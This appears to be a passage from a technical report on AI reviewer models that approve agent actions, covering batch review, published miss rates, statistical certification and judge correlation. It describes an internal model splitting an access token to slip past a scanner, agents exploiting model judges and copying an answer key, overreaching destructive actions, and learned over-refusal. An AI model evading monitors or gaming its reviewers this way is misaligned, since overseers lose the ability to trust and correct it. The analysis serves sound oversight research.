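A company also has to decide how many actions the reviewer judges at once. Reviewing a plan of several calls costs less than reviewing each call separately, and the reviewer can check whether the calls fit together. *Prefix Executability* (2026) gives a checklist for reviewing such plans. Each call must fit its tool's schema and meet the tool's preconditions. Each value must come from the request, the known state or an earlier step, and the agent must collect information before using it. The plan's changes must be compatible with the current state and with one another. According to the paper, passing this checklist does not replace a check after execution.

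A plan reviewer may reject too much. *VReAct* (2026) reports a tiny pilot in which a model rejected all five plans it reviewed. The agent then worked without a plan, which was the better method in that pilot. Of the 12 runs that followed a plan, one was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 without one. A reviewer that rejects everything will look good when most proposals are bad.

In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) directly tested the effect of the number of actions. They took reference traces from AppWorld and from a retail desk modelled on τ²-bench. They made each faulty version by replacing one write with another that the database would accept, such as cancelling a different customer's order, exchanging an item for the wrong variant, or changing an address without being asked. As in Mohammadi's paired tests, each faulty case differed from its correct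 counterpart in a single call.

The fault was always in the last action under review. Six models reviewed that action either alone or as the last in a batch of two, three, five or eight. A model reviewing it alone could see the earlier calls and their results. In a batch of eight, the seven calls before it had also only been proposed, so they had no results yet.

The table shows results for three of the six models on the retail tasks. Each cell gives the share of faulty batches rejected, then the share of correct batches rejected.

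| Actions per review | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% / 42% | 99% / 3% | 96% / 10% |
| 2 | 80% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 29% |
| 3 | 90% / 55% | 100% / 32% | 99% / 55% |
| 5 | 92% / 81% | 100% / 74% | over 99% / 90% |
| 8 | 97% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The reviewers rejected more batches of every kind as the batches got longer, so the higher catch rate doesn't show that longer batches are safer. At eight actions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every batch. In both domains, all six models had their largest gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate at one or two actions.

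On the retail tasks, most of this happens because the reviewer can't see the results of earlier calls in the batch. When Han and colleagues gave Llama those results, its false-alarm rate for batches of eight actions fell from 94% to 29%, and the gap between its catch rate and false-alarm rate rose from 0.04 to 0.49. On AppWorld, the same change removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms. In actual use, these results aren't available because the calls haven't run yet. Giving the reviewer results predicted by a model recovered almost none of the loss at eight actions.

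To prevent this problem, the instructions prohibited treating a missing result as evidence of an error and required every rejection to name a specific fault. Llama still rejected a correct batch of five because an order "has not been observed yet".

The reviewers' false alarms were partly reasonable. In the retail batches of eight, about 42% of the earlier steps contained an identifier that appears only in the result of a call that hadn't run. No real agent could have known that identifier when writing the plan, so it looks invented. However, Han and colleagues report that false alarms also rose in batches where every value had a visible source and in batches that an agent had drafted itself.

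The exact rates are less certain than the trend. Claude raised one false alarm when reviewing single actions in the retail test, but that test has only 31 correct cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%. On AppWorld, which has 200 correct cases, Claude rejected 31% of correct single actions and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 53%. The correct cases came from reference traces, and reviewers rejected a smaller share of correct calls written by an agent. When reviewing one call at a time, Llama rejected 9% of the correct agent-written calls and 42% of the reference calls.

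The planted faults may also be unlike real ones. The agent in the study made 113 wrong writes on its own, and none affected another customer. In two small samples of such natural errors, the catch rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with three actions than with one, but both confidence intervals included zero.

A reviewer can also miss an error in the middle of a longer batch. Qwen2.5-14B caught every fault in the last of eight actions but only 24% of those in the fourth, even though it rejected every correct batch of eight. This is presumably because a reviewer in this study returns the longest opening part of the batch that it considers safe, so it can object to the last action and still let the fourth one run.

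Longer batches save few tokens, the units of text that models process. Each review has a fixed overhead of about 655 tokens, so reviewing eight actions at a time instead of two saves about 246 tokens per action.

To allow for unequal costs, Han and colleagues subtract w times the false-alarm rate from the catch rate. If a share π of actions is faulty,

w = (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)

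If 5% of refunds are faulty and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, w is 0.95. Han and colleagues analysed three models this way, and batches of one or two actions scored best whenever w was at least 0.41. If a miss costs 100 times as much, w falls to 0.19, and a long batch sometimes scores higher, but its score is then at most 0.08 above that of a program that rejects everything. A refund desk in that position needs a stronger check, such as a person, more than it needs longer batches.

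### Error rates of reviewers in live use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the reviewers that approve actions in their programming agents. Almost all published rates for these reviewers come from the developers or from firms they hired. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an exception, a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Who measured | Cases | Result |
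|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Employees' ordinary tool calls | Anthropic | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Anthropic | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | Vendor hired by Anthropic | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not published | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
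| Auto mode | Actions in vague or risky software tasks | Stress test reported by BestHub | 253 | Missed 81%, blocked 20% of acceptable actions |
| Codex Auto-review | Actions that users had approved | OpenAI | Not published | Rejected 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's intent | OpenAI | Not published | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic hostile instructions | OpenAI | Not published | Missed 0.7% |

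### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's low false-alarm rate comes from a two-stage design. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons step by step and decides again. The filter alone would block 8.5% of ordinary calls and miss 6.6% of real overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cuts the share of ordinary calls blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%, because an action is blocked only if both stages flag it.

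With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The stress test found a far higher miss rate, with auto mode letting through 115 of 142 overreaching actions. Its 128 scenarios cover four routine tasks, such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and vary how precise the request is, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting is. Claude Opus labelled the resulting actions, and people verified the labels.

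According to the published rates, auto mode's classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 actions and passed 64. The other 51 of those 115 never reached it, because auto mode allows some kinds of action, such as edits inside the project, without review. As BestHub points out, the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The stress test consists of scenarios designed to make overreach likely.

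Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Requiring both approvals would have blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

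These testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving a harmful command, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many of them don't read the requests closely either. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

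Evidence from real use also favors auto mode over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

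The improvement against Apollo's attacks came mainly from giving the classifier more information about the environment. The classifier now receives the current status of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before an upload. Similarly, a program at a refund desk could look up the authorised amount for A17 and show the reviewer "$85" next to the proposed "$100", without showing it any text a customer wrote.

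The classifier did worse on the overreach test when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI made the opposite choice and gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and the tool results. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, although it rarely does. It could therefore tell whether the desk had authorised $85 or $100, but misleading text from the agent or a web page can also reach it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own attack tests, found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

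Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

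The 99.1% approval rate on actions that users had approved measures convenience more than accuracy. A program that approved everything would score 100%, and users approve many requests without reading them. The miss rates are more informative, but without sample sizes their precision is unknown. The 0.7% miss rate for hostile instructions covers only three kinds of attack. With deletions and data tampering included, the miss rate is 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

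Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios with hostile instructions, running each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and a sandbox, compared with 19% with neither, so the two together seem to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

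### Actions that are harmless one at a time

A reviewer that judges each action separately can miss a plan spread over several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. A scanner blocked its command for containing an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

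OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects an attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

This is consistent with the finding that short reviews work best. Han and colleagues lengthened the list of actions that had not yet run, which left the reviewer with fewer results. OpenAI's monitor reads actions that have already run and their results. A refund desk can combine the two approaches by asking for a verdict on one proposed call and showing the reviewer everything that came before it. That would let the reviewer detect, for example, that an agent had split a forbidden $100 refund into payments of $85 and $15.

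The evidence for the monitor is limited. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives no error rates or number of cases. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

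## When a reviewer's approval could count as certification

Suppose a refund desk handles 1,000 actions a day, 2% of them are faulty, and its reviewer misses 15% of the faulty ones. The reviewer then sees 20 faulty actions a day and approves three of them. That may be much better than having no reviewer. But if an auditor asks how the company knows that the $85 refund on order A17 was correct, the reviewer's approval is a good answer only if the company can show where the 15% miss rate comes from and why it still applies.

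An approval counts as certification when a stated bound on the error rate backs it, for a stated class of actions and conditions. The argument that a reviewer model can provide this rests on four claims:

1. The reviewer's view contains whatever decides whether an action is correct.
2. The reviewer's miss rate is known and low on the kinds of fault the agent really makes.
3. If that rate isn't low enough, further reviewers catch what the first one missed.
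4. The rate still holds after the agent changes, even if developers train it on the reviewer's verdicts.

The company wants to bound the share of approved actions that are faulty. If p is the share of all actions that are faulty, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, that share is

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer in the example approves 3 faulty actions and 882 correct ones a day, so 0.34% of approved actions are faulty. The formula includes p, the agent's error rate, so a certificate can stop being valid even if the reviewer stays the same. If the agent starts making twice as many mistakes, the reviewer approves 6 faulty actions a day instead of 3.

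### Whether the view is sufficient

For many actions it isn't, as with a refund that the bank later rejects or one based on a wrong delivery date in the company's records. Faults like these put a floor under the miss rate. The reviewer flags them only as often as it flags correct actions, so it misses a share 1 − f of them. If they make up a share u of all faults, then

m ≥ u(1 − f)

With u at 5% and f at 10%, the miss rate is at least 4.5%, even with a more capable model. To get it below 1%, the company would have to cut u to about 1.1% or flag far more correct actions.

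The best reply is to certify a narrower claim. Instead of "the customer received the right amount", the company can certify that the proposed refund matches the amount its records authorised at the time of review. A later check of the payment system can cover the bank's part. This is reasonable, but the narrower the claim, the less a model is needed to check it. Ordinary code can compare $100 with $85 without a one-in-seven error rate. A model reviewer is most useful for claims that no program can check, such as whether a reply promises something the desk never arranged, but labelled examples of those faults are also the hardest to collect.

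### How many faulty cases a test needs

A miss rate estimated from a few cases is nearly useless for certification. If the reviewer misses 3 of the 20 faulty actions in one day, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%.

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. A reviewer with miss rate m catches all of n independent faulty cases with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate for which this probability is still 5% gives an upper bound with 95% one-sided confidence:

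m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A company that wants a 1% upper bound on the miss rate therefore needs 299 faulty cases with no misses. With one miss it needs 473 cases, and with two it needs 628. Even a reviewer whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

Adjusting the prompt after a failed test and trying again makes it more likely that a reviewer will pass by luck. If a company tests ten versions on separate sets of 299 cases, and each version has a true miss rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the developers can tune the prompt to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt on a subset of 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the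 same prompt agreed 51.9% of the time. If each repository counts once, that is 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge agreed with the labels on only 16 of the 39 repositories outside the tuning subset.

The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and makes ten variants of each, and the reviewer's results within a scenario correlate at 0.5. Those 300 cases are roughly equivalent to 55 independent ones, so a result with no errors gives a bound of about 5% instead of 1%. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four different sentences, so they were closer to four independent cases than to 50.

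A more serious objection is that the test faults may not resemble real ones. Mohammadi's step-checker caught most planted early stops but fewer than half of the real ones. The published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode also vary widely depending on which cases are used.

The company can answer this objection by sampling real actions, but if 2% of them are faulty, people have to label about 14,950 actions to find 299 faults. The desk takes 15 days to produce that many actions, and all of them would need labelling. People have to examine the approved actions as carefully as the flagged ones, using evidence the reviewer doesn't see. A state check can do some of the labelling, but errors in its answer key would carry over into the certificate. Planted faults take much less work and can show that a reviewer is not good enough. They can't establish the miss rate on live actions unless someone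 has shown that planted and real faults are equally hard to detect.

### E-valuator

Many reviewers return a score after each step of a run, and someone has to choose the threshold for stopping the agent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose it with a guaranteed error rate.

A well-calibrated score does not provide such a guarantee. In one of their examples, a reviewer accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. A developer who stops every run with a 1% or lower chance of success, hoping for a false-alarm rate of about 1%, would stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

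Checking after every step creates a second problem, because each check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. E-valuator handles both problems as follows:

1. The developer collects runs with the reviewer's scores and a label for each run (success or failure), and splits them into two sets.
2. On the first set, a simple classifier learns to estimate, at each step t, the probability gₜ that the run will succeed given the scores so far.
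3. A formula turns that probability into a ratio Mₜ, which estimates how much more likely these scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
4. On the second set, the program records the highest value of M that each successful run ever reaches, and sets a threshold c that few of those highest values exceed.
5. In live use, the program computes M after every step and stops the run if M exceeds c.

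The ratio in step 3 is

Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of runs that succeed. If 80% of runs succeed but the classifier now gives this one a 20% chance, M is 4 × 4, or 16. Because step 4 uses each run's highest value, the guarantee covers the whole run, however many steps it takes.

The developer chooses two numbers, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the second set, the rule stops at most a share α of successful runs. This needs at least

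n = log δ / log(1 − α)

successful runs in the second set. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, n is 299, for the same reason as before: 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. With fewer runs the method sets the threshold at infinity and never stops anything.

This guarantee limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, E-valuator stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones, missing the other 22% of failures. Using the reviewer's raw scores instead stopped 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones, well over the limit.

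Sadhuka and colleagues point out in a footnote that a developer can swap the two hypotheses and bound the miss rate instead. A refund desk would need this version. The calibration set would then have to contain 299 failed runs, and the program would approve a refund only if the run's scores were sufficiently unlike those of failed runs. But with a weak reviewer, the program would approve almost no correct refunds. The desk would also do better to apply the threshold once, to the proposed payment, because the swapped test could otherwise approve a run before its last step.

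The method's main attraction is that it makes no assumption about how good the reviewer is. But if good and bad runs have the same distribution of scores, no threshold does better than guessing. The guarantee also requires correct labels, and new runs must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering, where a wrong result changes nothing outside the conversation. The proof allows its use on refunds too, but it is harder to defend the assumption that the distribution stays the same there, because the agent, the customers and the policy can all change.

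### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer misses 15% of faults, a second one seems an easy remedy. When the two make independent errors, they both miss only 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25% of faults, and the number that gets through falls from three a day to about one every two days. But if 10% of all faults are ones that both reviewers miss, the joint miss rate is 10%, and two still get through every day. In general, the joint miss rate for two equally good reviewers is

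m² + φ·m(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. The 10% case corresponds to a φ of about 0.61.

Measured correlations between model judges are lower than that, but far from zero. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

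k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which comes to 2.18 for this panel. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred judges of this kind would be worth about 2.5 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different developers makes their verdicts only partly independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges and estimated that, even when all ten agree, they provide only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. The correlation averaged 0.24 between different models and was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same model with only the random seed changed. None of these figures measures missed faults in tool calls. If the correlations carried over, two reviewers that each miss 15% of faults would both miss about 5% of them at a correlation of 0.24 and about 7% at 0.39.

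Repeated samples from a single model are likely to share even more errors, and Mohammadi's majority vote over three samples did no better than one pass. Requiring every reviewer to approve also adds false alarms. If each of two reviewers independently flags 10% of the desk's 980 correct actions, together they hold up 186 a day instead of 98.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier uses an answer key to check every action that changes something. Code checks that values such as an email's identifier match exactly, and a model judges only flexible text such as the email's contents. On 450 human-labelled runs, this verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a model judge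 alone. If a "positive" is a successful run, as seems likely from these figures, the model judge alone passed about a third of the roughly 310 failed runs, and the combined verifier passed one or two.

The desk has no answer key for live requests, but code can still confirm the order number and the authorised amount, so the model only has to judge the reply. The company can also avoid assuming anything about correlations by treating the whole arrangement as one reviewer and counting how many of 299 faulty cases get past it.

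### When the agent changes

A reviewer's miss rate is an average over the kinds of fault the agent makes, so a new agent can change the rate even when the reviewer stays the same. Suppose 90% of the old agent's faults are wrong amounts, of which the reviewer misses 1%, and 10% are invented promises, of which it misses 82%, as Mohammadi's step-checker did. The overall miss rate is 9.1%. If a new version of the agent makes a tenth as many wrong amounts but just as many invented promises, the miss rate rises to about 44%.

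| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts | 900 | 90 |
| Invented promises | 100 | 100 |
| Faults missed | 91 | 83 |
| Miss rate | 9.1% | 44% |

The new agent is better by any reasonable standard, and slightly fewer faults get through. But a certificate that gives a miss rate of 9.1% is now wrong, because the actual rate is almost five times as high. Even if the company cares only about how many faults get through, it would have to test the reviewer on the new agent's faults to know that this number fell, and another update might raise it by making invented promises more common.

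### Training the agent on the verdicts

Training an agent on a reviewer's verdicts tends to make the faults that the reviewer catches rarer, but it rewards work with undetected faults as much as correct work. The agent's remaining faults therefore tend to become mostly ones that the reviewer can't detect, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

In the clearest experiment, reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math word problems, with the reasoning before each answer suppressed. A model judge with no reference answers supplied the reward. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, by the end it must also have accepted at least 74 of every 80 wrong ones, a miss rate of at least 92.5%. The same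 calculation gives a miss rate of at least 65% at the start, so the judge was already a poor reviewer before training raised its miss rate.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the errors. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them, and neither a stronger judge nor training against the panel solved the problem. A reward that removed the judge's dependence on the answer it was shown did solve it, keeping the rate of accepted errors at zero. Ma and colleagues got a similar benefit for tool arguments by having a separate model write the expected value without seeing the agent's.

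Zhou also notes that the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy, which is two percentage points for an agent that is right 98% of the time. That is reassuring when comparing average scores, but not when treating approval as a certificate, because a two-point gap would mean the judge had passed all 20 of the desk's daily faults.

Agents that act in software show similar behaviour, although the published evidence is thinner. Froger and colleagues report that an agent in training learned to exploit the model judge in their verifier, and that they added a check to stop it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a self-improving agent whose score from the judge rose because its wording came to match what the judge rewarded, while its precision at finding defects did not change. In another case, an agent found the answer key and copied from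 it. The developers noticed because the agent passed a test case that was accidentally impossible to pass honestly. A company could plant such cases on purpose.

Not every error in a reward spreads to new questions, however. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

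Systematic errors did spread to new questions. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Those 12 answers came from a set of 750 questions, yet after training, one of the models refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt about these answers. The model could still give the right capitals when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", answering 94% of the refused questions correctly.

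These patterned errors were false alarms, not misses, and the experiment involved no tools. Still, it suggests that if the refund desk's reviewer wrongly rejects refunds with a restocking fee, the agent might learn to send all such customers to a human. A certificate that gives only the miss rate would not reveal this. The form of an answer also spread, since judges that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions. An invented promise might spread too, because it is more like a form than a fact, and an agent can add "a courier will come tomorrow" to almost any reply.

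Developers who want to train on verdicts anyway have two main options: use a more accurate reviewer, or keep updating the reviewer during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 combinations of judge and trained model and found that more accurate judges were fooled less deeply. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so the effect could be strong or slight. For the second option, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current agent's own runs so that the reviewer keeps up with new behaviour. The survey also calls keeping judges reliable under sustained training an open challenge. Both options may lower the miss rate, but certification would still require measuring it again after training, on faults made by the trained agent.

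### What ParaAgent's validation leaves open

Developers who train agents on a reviewer's verdicts sometimes test the reviewer first, but the usual test doesn't measure the most important error. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent, with 4 billion parameters, to find and call tools in a simulated environment. Part of its reward came from Qwen3-235B, which read the task, the tool results and the final answer, then gave separate verdicts on whether the answer completed the task, whether the tool results supported its claims, and whether those results were sufficient evidence. Only an answer that passed all three earned the full reward.

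To validate this judge, the team compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 "gold" trajectories. The verdicts matched the labels 89% of the time for completeness, 83% for support and 81% for sufficiency. The paper concludes that the judge provides a reliable reward.

Agreement alone can't support that conclusion, because the paper doesn't report how often the judge approved bad runs. If 10 of the 100 answers were incomplete, the judge could have approved all 10, wrongly rejected one good answer, and still reached 89%. If 50 were incomplete, it could have wrongly approved at most 11 of them, or 22%. The full reward also depends on three verdicts, and the published figures imply only that all three were right in somewhere between 53% and 81% of the trajectories. A test on a fixed set of trajectories also can't show how the judge performs on answers that the agent learns to write during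 training.

The agent may have improved, but the results don't show by how much. On ToolBench, where another model judges success, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 32% to 50%. On API-Bank, which a program scores, it rose from 20% to 24%, or from 10 to 12 of 50 tasks. A simpler version of the training, which added the rewards together before normalising them, raised the ToolBench rate to 47%, but API-Bank success fell to 7 of 50 tasks. This could happen if the agent learned to get approval from model judges without doing the tasks better. But a difference of three tasks could easily be chance, the two benchmarks contain different tasks, and the accuracy of individual API calls rose with both versions of the training. Yue and colleagues could test this by having people label a sample of answers that the judge approved late in training and counting the bad ones.

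### What a certificate would state

A defensible certificate would give the reader enough detail to tell when it no longer applies. The refund desk's might look like this, with invented test results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds of up to $200 on a single order |
| Claim | The order is the one the customer named, and the amount is the one the desk authorised |
| View | The request, every earlier call with its full result, and the authorised amount, which a program looks up at the time of review |
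| Miss rate | 0 of 299 faulty refunds from live use; at most 1% with 95% confidence |
| False-alarm rate | 12 of 400 correct refunds, or 3% (95% interval about 2% to 5%) |
| Fault rate before review | 2% of proposed refunds |
| Versions | The agent, the reviewer, both prompts and the software that runs them |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as a version or the refund policy changes |

At 1,000 refunds a day, a reviewer with a 1% miss rate would let through one faulty refund every five days on average, or about 18 before the certificate expires. The certificate doesn't cover replies, so a reply that mentions an invented courier would not breach it. It also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately looks for ways past the reviewer, since the 299 faults came from ordinary mistakes.

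The company can also audit a random sample of approved refunds while the certificate is in force. If people check 2,995 of them and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of approved refunds are faulty. At 50 checks a day, this takes two months. If 2% of proposed refunds are faulty, that result would rule out a miss rate above roughly 5%. The audit could therefore reveal a large decline in the reviewer's accuracy, but it couldn't confirm that the miss rate is still 1%.

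Developers who want to train the agent on verdicts should use a different reviewer for that and keep the certified one out of training. Because reviewers share errors, the agent may still learn faults that both of them miss, so the certificate should expire at the end of each round of training.
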